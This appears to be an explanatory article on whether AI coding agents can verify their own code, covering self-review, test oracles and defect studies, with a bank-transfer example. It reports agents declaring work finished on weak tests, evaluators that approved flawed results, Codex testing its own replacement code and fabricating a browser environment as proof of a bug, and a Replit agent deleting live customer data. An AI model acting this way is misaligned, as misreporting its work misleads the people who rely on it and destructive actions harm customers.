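# Can AI coding systems check their own code for correctness, security and data corruption?

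## What it means for a coding agent to check its own output

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit code and run programs in a loop until it judges a task done. The model alone only produces a likely continuation of the text it is given, so it can write a program but cannot save it, run it or see what happens. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, adds those abilities by giving the model tools. It also runs checks and decides what happens next. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) summarizes this as Agent = Model + Harness. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known coding agents.

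The harness sends the model standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, such as one that runs a command in a terminal. When the model's reply contains a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. It resends everything because the model remembers nothing between calls, as the programmer Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, stress that nothing changes on disk until the harness runs a tool, contrary to the common belief that the model acts directly. Any evidence about whether the code works therefore reaches the model as text from the harness, and without that text the model can only judge the code by reading it.

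A test here is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of asking the agent to "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. If something still fails, it repeats the process. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools and writes its answer.

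Problems arise because the model that wrote the code also decides when it is finished. The UT Austin slides describe an agent that wrote a solution, reread it, approved it and stopped without running anything. The software company LangChain kept the model fixed and changed the harness around it, mainly by requiring the agent to run a verification step before finishing. The agent's score on a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5. Running the code is a better check than rereading it, but it can still miss mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents long series of requests from real open-source projects and found that the agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake.

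### Three bugs in two lines

A very small program can show how a test might miss a mistake. It moves money from one account to another and keeps the balances in a file. In the code below, `read_balance` looks up an account's balance in that file and `write_balance` stores a new balance.

```python
def transfer(source, target, amount):
    write_balance(source, read_balance(source) - amount)
    write_balance(target, read_balance(target) + amount)
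```

An obvious test puts 100 in account A and nothing in account B, moves 10, and looks at the result:

```python
def test_transfer():
    write_balance("A", 100)
    write_balance("B", 0)
    transfer("A", "B", 10)
    assert read_balance("A") == 90
    assert read_balance("B") == 10
```

The function passes the test but contains three serious defects. A serious defect is a fault that harms users through a wrong result that matters, a security flaw or damaged data.

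One is a correctness bug, which gives a wrong result on some legitimate input. The function does not compare the amount with the balance, so a request to move 150 out of an account holding 100 leaves the account at minus 50. Another is a security bug, which lets someone do or learn something they should not. The function does not check who is calling, so if a website passes requests straight to it, any visitor who knows the name of account A can empty that account. The last is a corruption bug, which loses stored data, damages it or makes it inconsistent. The function writes to the file twice, and if the power fails after the first write, A has lost 10 and B has gained nothing. Swapping the two lines does not help, because the same power failure would then add 10 to B without taking it from A.

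| Event | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any transfer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The test moves 10 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Overdraft: a customer moves 150 | −50 | 150 | 100 |
| Theft: a stranger moves 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Crash between the two writes of a transfer of 10 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The test could run a million times and still pass, because it moves less money than the account holds, doesn't check who owns the account, and probably won't be interrupted in the fraction of a second it takes. Better rules help, but each catches only some of the faults. A rule that the total must stay the same exposes only the crash, and a rule that no balance may fall below zero exposes only the overdraft. The theft breaks neither rule, since it leaves the total unchanged and no balance negative.

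These problems also have separate remedies. In a bank transfer example from Aalto University's database course *Transactions and multi-step operations*, a constraint on the balance rejects an overdraft, while a transaction prevents a half-finished transfer by grouping several writes so that either all of them take effect or none does. The tutorial for the database PostgreSQL teaches transactions with a payment from Alice to Bob, and SQLite, a smaller database, keeps transactions all-or-nothing even if the operating system crashes or the power fails. An agent could add both the constraint and the transaction and still let unauthorized users access the account.

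Calling the overdraft a bug also assumes that the bank forbids overdrafts. Some banks allow them, and those two lines of code don't show which kind of bank this is. A checker needs an oracle, the technical name for whatever it uses to judge whether a program's behaviour is wrong, and here the oracle has to come from somebody who knows the bank's rules. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* says that no check can establish correctness if the human never specified what they wanted.

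### How much of the checker is "self"

In self-evaluation, the system that wrote the code also decides, with or without tools, whether the code is sound. Some forms of self-evaluation are much more independent than others.

The least independent check is review by the same model in the same conversation, where the user or the harness asks the model whether it missed anything. The conversation still contains the model's reasons for writing the function as it did, so, as UT Austin's *Orchestration patterns* puts it, "agreement is the easy continuation." *Harness design for long-running application development*, an Anthropic engineer's account of building long-running agents, reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre.

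The harness can instead give the change to the same model in a new conversation, without the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends using a second agent in this way, on the grounds that fresh context makes it less biased. But the second agent has the same training, so if the model tends to overlook a crash between two writes, it may well overlook it again. The Anthropic engineer found a separate evaluator much easier to make sceptical than the agent that had done the work, but early versions of the evaluator still identified real problems, then dismissed them and approved the result.

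A different model has different training and perhaps different blind spots. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in the original conversation, in a fresh conversation and by a different model, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. On a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct, the fresh conversation scored 28.6% and the original 27.1%, not a significant difference. (An earlier report by Song had favoured the fresh conversation, but the new analysis drops one run of uncertain provenance.) Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the outside model, so its advantage may have come from the outside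 model being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

The effect of self-review also depends on which model wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), telling the model to review its own draft had opposite effects for Claude and Codex. The paper's most plausible explanation is that Claude does more checking than Codex while writing, so a second look adds little for Claude but has more room to improve Codex's code.

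Finally, the agent can run a test runner, a type checker or a proof checker, none of which contains a model. A proof checker is used in formal verification to check a proof that the program meets a precise statement of what it must do. These tools are not biased toward approving the code, and they normally give the same result on the same input. But the agent often writes the test, chooses the tool and interprets the output, and each of those steps can reintroduce the model's assumptions. For example, if the agent wrote `test_transfer`, the test runner will correctly report that 10 moved from A to B, but it won't check any requirement the agent left out of the test.

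An agent that can run code may also run the wrong version of it. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), OpenAI's Codex reviewed 300 short programs with permission to run them. It ran commands in 171 of the reviews. In 168 of those it replaced the program with its own repaired version and ran only that, and in one it ran the original. For this reason, some companies don't let the agent decide whether or what to test. In Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, the harness runs every relevant build and test before the agent can propose a change, and blocks the proposal if one fails.

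### When the checking happens

"Continuous" checking has three meanings, and they differ mostly in how much damage a bug can do before someone or something notices it.

Checks at every edit run inside the agent's loop. They have to be quick, so they are things like fast tests and type checks, and their results go straight back to the model while the change is still in progress. For the transfer program, these checks would include `test_transfer` and a test of an attempted overdraft.

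Checks at every merge run just before or after a change joins the version of the program that everybody shares. Most software teams use an automatic system called continuous integration, which builds the whole program and runs the full set of tests. This stage allows time for slower tests, such as killing the transfer program at many different moments and inspecting the file after each crash. Spotify adds a model as a judge, which compares the proposed change with the original request. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent corrected itself in half of those cases. Spotify has not formally evaluated the judge, so these figures don't show how many of the vetoes were right. The company most fears a change that passes every test at this stage and is still wrong. The two-line transfer function with its passing test would be an example.

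After release, the checks run against the program in use. A nightly job could add up all the balances and raise an alarm if the total has changed. Feedback from production covers conditions that nobody thought to test, but a customer has usually hit the bug by then. An agent can do part of this work too. *Loop engineering* describes one that runs every hour, looks for new bug reports and tries to fix the bugs. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* puts the traditional wait for feedback at roughly minutes for continuous integration, days for a human tester and weeks for production.

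Late checking does more harm when an agent writes the code, because the agent goes on to build on its own mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta chained requests in groups of twenty, each starting from whatever code the last one had left. The agents completed about 95% of requests when given them one at a time on sound code. Twenty independent successes at that rate would have a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the agents got through 39% of the chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. Once a mistake had slipped through, the next request failed about twice as often. The agents left 51% of chains in working order at the end. That rose to 59% when, after each failed request, they got a single outside message that verification had failed and one chance to repair the code.

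### Misses and false positives

A check can miss a real defect or report one that doesn't exist, which is called a false positive. Its miss rate is the share of real defects it fails to report. Suppose a check reviews a hundred changes, ten of which have a serious defect, and flags twelve. Eight of the flags are right, so the check has missed two of the ten defects, a miss rate of 20%. The other four flags are false positives, out of ninety sound changes.

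A false positive rate or a miss rate means little alone, because a check can avoid all false positives by approving everything and all misses by rejecting everything. Cuadron and Gupta found that models leaned toward one of these extremes when reviewing code. They showed ten models pairs of implementations of the same request, one correct and one wrong. Seven models were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were strict and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

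Farrag's results are far better than Cuadron and Gupta's. In a batch of 100 short Python and Java functions, 10 of them buggy, six models asked only for a verdict would catch 9.9 of the buggy ones and wrongly reject 3.3 of the 90 correct ones. The Codex agent in the same study caught all 157 buggy programs, but it also rejected 26 of 143 that the study had labelled correct. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two studies used different kinds of bugs. Farrag's were mostly known faults in small, self-contained functions with written requirements. Cuadron and Gupta used mistakes that agents had made in real projects and then submitted as finished work, so the easy ones were presumably already gone. The mistakes that remain are the ones that matter when a coding agent checks its own output.

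The choice of model can matter as much. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models rewrote old code and then judged whether their own version behaved the same way. They approved 83 of the 262 rewrites that had changed the behaviour, a miss rate of 31.7%. But hardly any of the ten models were near that average. Five missed almost none of their own errors, and the other five missed between 20% and all of them.

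False positives become a bigger problem as code improves. If only one change in a hundred were defective, the imaginary check above, with the same rates, would raise between five and six false alarms for every real defect it caught, and people who get that many false alarms tend to stop reading them. The number of missed defects grows with the volume of changes. If agents produce a thousand changes a day, one in a hundred has a serious defect and the checks miss a tenth of those, then one serious defect reaches users every day. Anthropic reports that its merges per day have grown more than tenfold, and at ten times the volume the same checks would let through ten serious defects a day.

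Two questions remain. The first is whether serious defects are inherent in systems that write code this way, or whether the rate of one in a hundred could eventually fall to almost zero. The second is how low the checks' rates of misses and false positives must be before people can stop reading the code.

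## Whether language models are bound to write serious bugs

People who call serious bugs inherent in AI-written code may mean one of three things. The first is that logic makes certainty about software impossible. Logic does set a limit, but a much narrower one than people often suppose. The second is that models typically write serious bugs when nobody checks their work. Unchecked models do write such bugs. The third and strongest claim is that no process built around a model, however thorough, can keep serious bugs from reaching users. That is probably false, although the best counterexample comes from a chip designer, not a software company.

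The case against the strongest claim goes like this:

1. A serious defect reaches users only if an author writes it and every check then misses it, so the defect rate belongs to the whole process and not to the author alone.
2. Looking for defects has become cheap.
3. Fallible authors backed by strong testing have shipped very few bugs.
4. The number of serious defects that users meet is therefore largely a choice about how much to spend on checking and repair.

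### What logic rules out

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly answer, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A semantic property concerns what a program does, such as whether it ever stops, rather than how its text looks. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never changes the total of the accounts" is such a property, so no checker can give the right answer about it for every program.

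Suppose a perfect checker existed for this example. Take any program P that doesn't touch the accounts, and write a new program that runs P and then adds 1 to account A if P finishes. The new program changes the total exactly when P finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work that out for every P, so the perfect checker can't exist.

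Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that decides correctly for every program, but it doesn't stop anyone from proving that one particular program is correct. A transfer function that makes both writes inside a database transaction is a few lines long and contains no loop, and it is easy to prove that it preserves the total if the database works as promised. The theorem also doesn't apply to a checker that may answer "don't know". Many type checkers reject every program that they can't show to be safe, including some harmless ones, and programmers rewrite the harmless ones until they pass. A coding agent can do the same, because it can choose to write a program that its checker can handle.

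Later results show the limits of letting a checker abstain. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that, for gatekeepers that may abstain, any finite set of rules leaves some safe programs uncertified. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, also allow abstention. They prove that an AI system that is both accurate and trusted about a property covered by Rice's theorem cannot also be a human-level reasoner, as they formally define those terms. In both cases some good programs go uncertified, but neither result implies that a checker must approve a bad one. Rice's theorem also applies to programs written by people, so it gives no reason to expect worse code from a model.

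### Written, then missed

Another argument is that a model will eventually write a bad program if it writes enough of them. A model usually picks each next word at random from a weighted list, and wrong words nearly always have some weight. Even if the chance of a serious defect were one in a million per change, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one in a million independent changes.

All of this is true, but it is equally true of a human programmer who makes one mistake in a million changes. The argument doesn't establish how likely a mistake is, and it leaves out the checks that come after the code is written. The rate at which defects reach users is the rate at which authors write them multiplied by the share that the checks miss. Better checks can therefore make up for an error-prone author, as long as they are good at catching the kinds of error that the author makes.

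Most studies look only at finished code, so they can't separate what a model gets wrong from what the checks miss. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examines the full transcripts of a real project, a 21,000-line tool for working out the data formats inside Apple's software. Claude wrote all of the code and all of the tests. The tests exposed a real error on 15 of the 105 occasions when Claude generated code (14.3%), and Claude corrected each error before committing the change to the project's history. Eight of the errors were in the tests, three were tests that Claude had failed to update after a correct change, and only four (3.8% of the occasions) were in the program.

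These figures count only the errors that the tests caught, so they don't show what share the tests missed. They also can't be compared with a human rate, since programmers routinely break and repair code between commits and Leith knows of nobody who has measured how often.

Studies of raw model output support the claim about unchecked models. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that the AI code was simpler and more repetitive than the human code and had more high-severity security vulnerabilities. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that, in Python, Java and C, the models' functions had roughly half the lines and half the branching complexity of human ones. These comparisons cover model output before anyone runs it, and the code a team ships after testing may be quite different.

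Models may make unfamiliar mistakes, which is a harder problem for the argument. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) includes interviews with 20 developers, eight of whom thought many AI faults resembled human ones. Almost all of them had also seen bugs they considered specific to AI. Code review and standard test practice developed around human mistakes, so they could miss a larger share of a model's mistakes.

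### Finding bugs is cheap, fixing them is not

The programmer Nolan Lawson argues in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now* (August 2026) that "the finding of the bugs has become nearly free". In his experience, agents will find as many bugs in a complex system as anyone asks for, including subtle ones that might have gone unnoticed for years. When they run out of bugs in a new change, they find old ones elsewhere in the program, so the developer only has to decide when to stop.

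This is one experienced developer's impression, and it doesn't show that the search finds every bug. A search that keeps finding bugs suggests that many remain. Even when searching takes little effort, models can miss the bug that matters, as seven of the ten did when they reviewed code for Cuadron and Gupta.

Lawson says that repair still takes work, because somebody has to judge how likely the bug is to occur, whether a fix might introduce another bug, and whether it would make the code harder to understand. He describes being mentally exhausted by yet another AI-generated bug report, and suspects that many of his peers have stopped reading such reports. An agent can take over the work by repeatedly reviewing the code and fixing what it finds, but Lawson finds that agents tend to add a special case for each bug until the code is a mess. He calls these special cases epicycles, after the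 circles that ancient astronomers kept adding to the planets' orbits to correct errors in their predictions.

The transfer program could easily accumulate patches in this way. After learning about the crash between the two writes, an agent might save a note in a second file before each transfer. After a second bug report, it might add code that reads the note and completes a half-finished transfer, and after a third, code to handle a crash while writing the note. Each patch fixes a real bug, but a database transaction would have made all three unnecessary.

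There is some evidence that agents' repairs introduce new problems. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used SonarQube, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns, to scan code before and after 1,210 bug fixes that agents had written and Python projects had accepted. Most of the new issues were signs of poor structure. New bugs were less common but often severe. The study compared agents only with each other, so it doesn't show whether people's fixes would have been better. Wrong diagnoses also lead to bad repairs, and in Leith's project roughly one in ten of Claude's explanations of a problem's cause was inaccurate.

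The evidence that AI help makes code harder to maintain is weaker. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomized trial, developers extended programs that other people had written, some with an AI assistant and some without. The trial found no reliable difference in how efficiently the developers worked. Those assistants were less autonomous than today's coding agents, so the result may not apply to code written by agents.

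Lawson's remedies are simpler designs, which make whole classes of bug impossible, and good tests. He had an agent build a version of IndexedDB, the database inside web browsers, and work through the public test suite that browser makers had refined over many years. The result scored close to 100%, so he could be reasonably sure it was sound. He points out that most companies have no comparable suite for their own code.

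### A chip designer that shipped almost no bugs

*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (Dan Luu, 2026) describes a company with very strong tests. Until 2013, Luu worked at Centaur, a small firm that designed Intel-compatible processors. It had roughly 20 logic designers, 20 test engineers, and about 1,000 machines constantly generating and running tests. About 80% of the machines ran new, randomly generated tests. The rest reran tests that had previously found bugs, and running all of those once took three months. Designers ran a ten-minute selection of tests before submitting a change, and one or two engineers sorted through the failures to remove false positives.

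Centaur's engineers did not review code by default. By Luu's account, the company shipped less than one significant user-visible bug a year. A group of engineers once read all of the code as an experiment, and he recalls that they found only a handful of bugs.

If this account is right, people who make ordinary mistakes can ship code with almost no serious defects even if nobody reads it. A test works the same way whoever wrote the program, so this should also be possible for code written by a model. But the account is one former employee's recollection, and Centaur differed from a typical software company in important ways.

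Centaur employed as many test engineers as designers and spent about a tenth of its time looking for bugs instead of adding features. Luu puts the total at 55% of all effort, so the company could have done 2.2 times as much development without testing. He doesn't think effort alone explains the result, and guesses that an ordinary software company devoting the same share to testing might only halve the gap. He gives more weight to the methods and to the engineers' skill, since some of them had specialized in testing for decades. A software company can't easily hire such people.

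A processor also has an unusually exact reference for correct behaviour. A chip that has to run the same programs as Intel's must follow the published instruction set, and its designers can compare its results with those of a simulator or an existing chip. A new payroll system has no such reference. Luu has often heard that hardware is different, and he replies that he has since tried the method on every kind of software people said it wouldn't work for, and it worked every time. His experience is good evidence that random testing finds bugs in ordinary software, but much weaker evidence that ordinary software can get down to one significant bug a year.

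It is also unclear how much of the test engineers' work an agent can do. Luu is comfortable shipping AI-written code that no human has reviewed, but he thinks the tests models write by default are poor. He warns that when agents make hundreds or thousands of changes a day, anything the tests don't cover gets worse quickly. His automated loops produce better results when several agents with different instructions criticize the work, but he hasn't managed to build one that keeps improving quality without feedback from a person or from the software in use.

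For example, Luu asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug and to prove it with a video. The video showed the feature working before the change and broken after it. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced the bug.

### AI-written and human-written code in use

If the defect rate depends on the whole process, AI-written code that goes through a normal process needn't be worse than human code. Several recent studies allow a rough comparison. They mostly count pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's shared code, and look for later signs of trouble such as reverts, which undo earlier changes.

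He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there.

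This happened while people were reading less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company was an unusually favourable place to try this because it gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects. He and his colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

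They are right to be cautious, because a revert happens only when somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Reverts are a poor measure of unexploited security bugs or damaged data that nobody has looked at. The version of `transfer` that lets a stranger empty an account could sit in a product for years without being reverted. When people review less of the code, they may notice fewer of the problems.

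The number of reverts can also grow while their share of all changes stays steady, and the harm to users depends on the number. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the share of reverts fell even though their number rose.

Results from public projects are more mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for changes that repaired a specific merged pull request within 30 days. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and a model judged the rest. When a person checked the model's positive verdicts, about 90% were correct. Within the same projects, the odds that an agent's change needed such a fix were 1.62 times those for a human's change (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

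*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used the same public dataset and nearly the same months but counted reverts over 90 days. It found that the agents differed more from each other than from people. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) counted reverts of commits, the smaller saved changes that make up a pull request, and also found that the result depended on the agent.

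| Study | Sign of trouble | Agent | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Fix within 30 days | Five agents together | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Kraishan | Revert within 90 days | Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Revert within 90 days | Claude Code | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Revert within 90 days | Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commit reverted | Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
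| Khosravani and Mockus | Commit reverted | OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

The rates for humans differ so much between studies that the studies can't all be measuring the same thing, so only comparisons within a study are worth much. Kraishan, for example, searched for revert messages on later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, so the count might include reverts of other changes to that file.

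Khosravani and Mockus also found that when a person fixed a bug, the previous commit to that file came from Claude Code only a third as often as expected from Claude Code's share of all commits. This result may overstate Claude Code's reliability because it counts only fixes made by people. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that people wrote 27% of the fixes to agents' changes and 89% of the fixes to human changes. If the same pattern holds in Khosravani and Mockus's data, counting only human fixes would make agents look about three times as reliable as they are, which would explain nearly the whole result.

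People also give agents different work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) sorted 9,428 pull requests by agents into topics. The most common were documentation, dependency updates and tests, where a serious bug is less likely than in code that moves money.

None of these studies assigned tasks at random, and most of the public data comes from 2025 agents, which newer ones have since surpassed. The studies still suggest that AI-written code that has gone through a project's normal checks causes problems at a rate in the same range as human code. This is evidence against the idea that models have a special, incurable tendency to write bugs. It is much weaker evidence about rare, serious defects, which these measures mostly miss.

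### What sceptics have seen

Averages like these can hide very bad experiences. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport describes a senior engineer in Silicon Valley who wrote to him in January, enthusiastic about Claude Code, which the engineer guessed had cut a week's task to two days. Months later the engineer wrote again to say that features he had generated with Claude Code had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. "I've never had quality issues like this before in my career," he wrote, and he now writes most of his code by hand.

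Developers who replied to the article had similar stories. One had used Claude Code on complicated reinsurance software and had to redo most of the work. The biggest change had fixed the intended case but broken all the others. Another spent days reviewing an AI-written bug fix, got it through a strict code review, and then found that he could barely explain it to his manager. Others reported good results. One had built several products with Claude Code and used Codex to review Claude's work. The products were running well, and some were earning money.

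People who write to a sceptical author are not a random sample, but their accounts are more consistent than they may seem. The successes were mostly new projects, while the reinsurance developer blamed a complicated and messy codebase. He and colleagues saw a possibly related difference in output, which AI raised by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The Silicon Valley engineer blamed the process as much as the model, because the bugs were hard to spot, code that somebody else wrote is hard to understand, and careful review was easy to skip when everyone was trying to work ten times as fast.

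*AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) gives examples of how such bugs go unnoticed. An agent might make a program retry a payment when it gets no answer, without attaching an identifier that lets the payment service recognize a repeat. The change looks sensible and works whenever the first attempt failed, but if the payment went through and only the answer got lost, the customer pays twice.

Hall also warns against blaming AI for every failure. The big outage at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 came from a fault in conventional automation. AI was more clearly at fault in a case from the same year, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted data from a customer's live application. Replit restored the data and then separated development databases from live ones by default, so that an agent working on the code could no longer reach the live data. The model could still make the same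 mistake, but it would do far less damage.

### How far the defect rate is a choice

The sceptics' stories support the idea that the process determines the defect rate, but they also show how people choose when rushed. Lawson doubts that software has become more polished since AI coding arrived. He argues that bugs have become much easier to find, while the tolerance for them has stayed the same. Companies reward visible new features, and an engineer who prevents an outage gets less credit than one who fixes an outage. The people making these choices are usually not the ones who lose money or data when a bug gets through.

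Even a company that wants very few serious defects can't simply choose its defect rate, because it doesn't know how many defects it has. Centaur could estimate its rate from years of customers using its chips. The maker of a new program knows only the bugs found so far, and a low count may mean either that the program has few bugs or that the checks missed many of them.

Spending more also helps only if the checks can detect a failure. Even Centaur's thousand machines would never report the theft from account A unless someone had specified the rule that the theft violates.

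## How a checker can tell that a program is wrong

Running `transfer` can't show whether an overdraft is a mistake. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from possibly wrong behaviour for a given input. If no automatic check can do this, a person has to judge each result. Without the instruction set as a reference, people would have had to check the enormous number of results from Centaur's machines themselves.

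### From crashes to human judgement

The table lists oracles by how much somebody has to know about a program before using them, starting with the least. Even a good oracle exposes a bug only if a test creates the right conditions, such as a request from a stranger or a power failure at a bad moment.

| Oracle | Overdraft | Theft | Power failure between the writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or memory checker | No | No | No |
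| Reference program | If the reference refuses overdrafts | If the reference checks who is calling | If the reference survives the same failure |
| Relation between two runs | Only if the tester knows the overdraft rule | Yes: the same request from the owner and from a stranger | Yes: an interrupted run and a complete one |
| Round trip | No | No | If the failure happens during the trip |
| Invariant | Yes: no balance falls below zero | Yes: only the owner can lower a balance | Yes: the total stays the same |
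| A person's judgement | If the person knows the bank's rules | If the person thinks of strangers | If the person thinks of power failures |

A crash is a sign of trouble in almost any program. Memory checkers such as AddressSanitizer catch more faults by stopping a program when, for example, it uses memory it has already released. Both methods work without any knowledge of what the program is for, so they can't expose the bugs in `transfer`, which returns normally after an overdraft or a theft. A power failure stops the program, but it would stop a correct program too, so the only evidence of the bug is in the balances left behind.

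In *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, Drescher (2026) argues that memory-safe languages such as Rust are shifting attention to logic bugs, which break a rule about how a program should work without misusing memory. All three bugs in `transfer` are logic bugs.

A reference program is a second program that does the same job as the one being tested. The tester gives both the same input and investigates any difference in their outputs. Engineers call this differential testing. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends it for coding agents, along with end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program, and property tests, which check a general rule on many inputs. An agent can also use a reference program to find out what it should build. In ProgramBench, a benchmark from Meta, agents must rebuild a program that they can run but not read. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench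 Vetted*, four leading agents spent 23 to 34% of their actions experimenting with the original program.

Two programs can give the same result and both be wrong. Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, compared C code from a Linux driver with a Rust version of it. Both produced the same value, but when the engineers looked at it, they found it was wrong. A multiplication could give a result too large for the space reserved for it, so the driver recorded a frame buffer size that was much too small, and sometimes zero.

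If there is no second program, a tester can compare two runs of the same one, which researchers call metamorphic testing. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that reads a Python package's code and documentation, proposes rules that the code should obey, and tests them. One rule was that a hash function, which computes a short label for a piece of data, should give different labels to different inputs. The agent found a function that gave every list the same label.

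It is easy to choose a relation that faulty code passes and correct code fails. One example is that moving 150 at once should have the same effect as moving 75 twice. If A starts with 100, the faulty `transfer` passes, because both routes leave A at minus 50. A correct version that forbids overdrafts fails, because it refuses the 150 but allows the first 75.

A round trip does something, undoes it and checks that the original has come back. Maaz and colleagues' agent found a bug in a function that splits a dictionary, a Python data structure, when the rejoined pieces didn't match the original. In `transfer`, moving 150 from A to B and back restores both balances, so the overdraft goes unnoticed. A round trip can reveal a power failure during an outward transfer of 10, because the return transfer leaves A with 100 and B with minus 10. A round trip also tests only the code it passes through.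 The compression program lean-zip has a proved round trip, but a malicious file could still make it run out of memory because the proof didn't cover the code that reads the archive's headers, according to kirancodes.me.

An invariant requires more knowledge, because somebody has to state a rule about the specific program. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, relies on a rule much like the ban on overdrafts: any transaction the network accepts must be able to pay at least its fees when it runs. Programmers can put such a rule into the code as an assertion, a line that stops the program if the rule is false. Adding `assert read_balance(source) >= 0` to the end of `transfer` turns a silent overdraft into a crash, which any fuzzer can detect. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore in which a language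 model writes these assertions.

But a model can guess the wrong rule. Maaz and colleagues ran their agent on more than 100 Python packages and reviewed 50 of its 984 bug reports by hand. Only 56% of those reviewed described real bugs, and 32% described real bugs worth reporting. When a model ranked the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid.

One invalid bug report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent noticed that for some years the function returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that they had intended this, because the function was using the older Julian calendar. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which rule is correct.

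### An experiment with 21 logic bugs

If logic bugs are hard to find because the rule is missing, telling a model the rule should help a lot. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested this with 21 bugs that developers had already fixed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the bugs became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, three from the compression program zstd and one from Brotli, which also compresses data.

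The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix and tried four methods:

- In agentic code review, an agent reads the code and looks for flaws.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the code is correct, without a proof checker, and treats each failure of the argument as a possible bug.
- In LLM-assisted fuzzing, the model helps a fuzzer run the program on many generated inputs.
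- In LLM-driven symbolic execution, the model directs a tool that treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and works out which values would send the program down each path.

The researchers tested each method under two conditions. In the blind trials, the model had only the source code and had to infer the invariant. In the informed trials, the researchers also gave it the invariant that the bug violated. They ran each method three times per bug and counted a bug as found if any of the three succeeded.

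| Method | Bugs found from source code alone | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| LLM-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| LLM-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed by the tool, out of 13 that the model found by reading |

The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run for grading. After the run, the researchers compared the old and fixed versions of the program on those inputs, and counted the bug as found if any input produced a different output or return value. The fixed version served as a reference program, which nobody has when looking for a new bug.

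The researchers assumed that a model understood which rule the program broke if it submitted a successful input. With 1,000 tries, some inputs could succeed by luck, but luck probably didn't contribute much, because blind fuzzing, which depends heavily on trying many inputs, found nothing.

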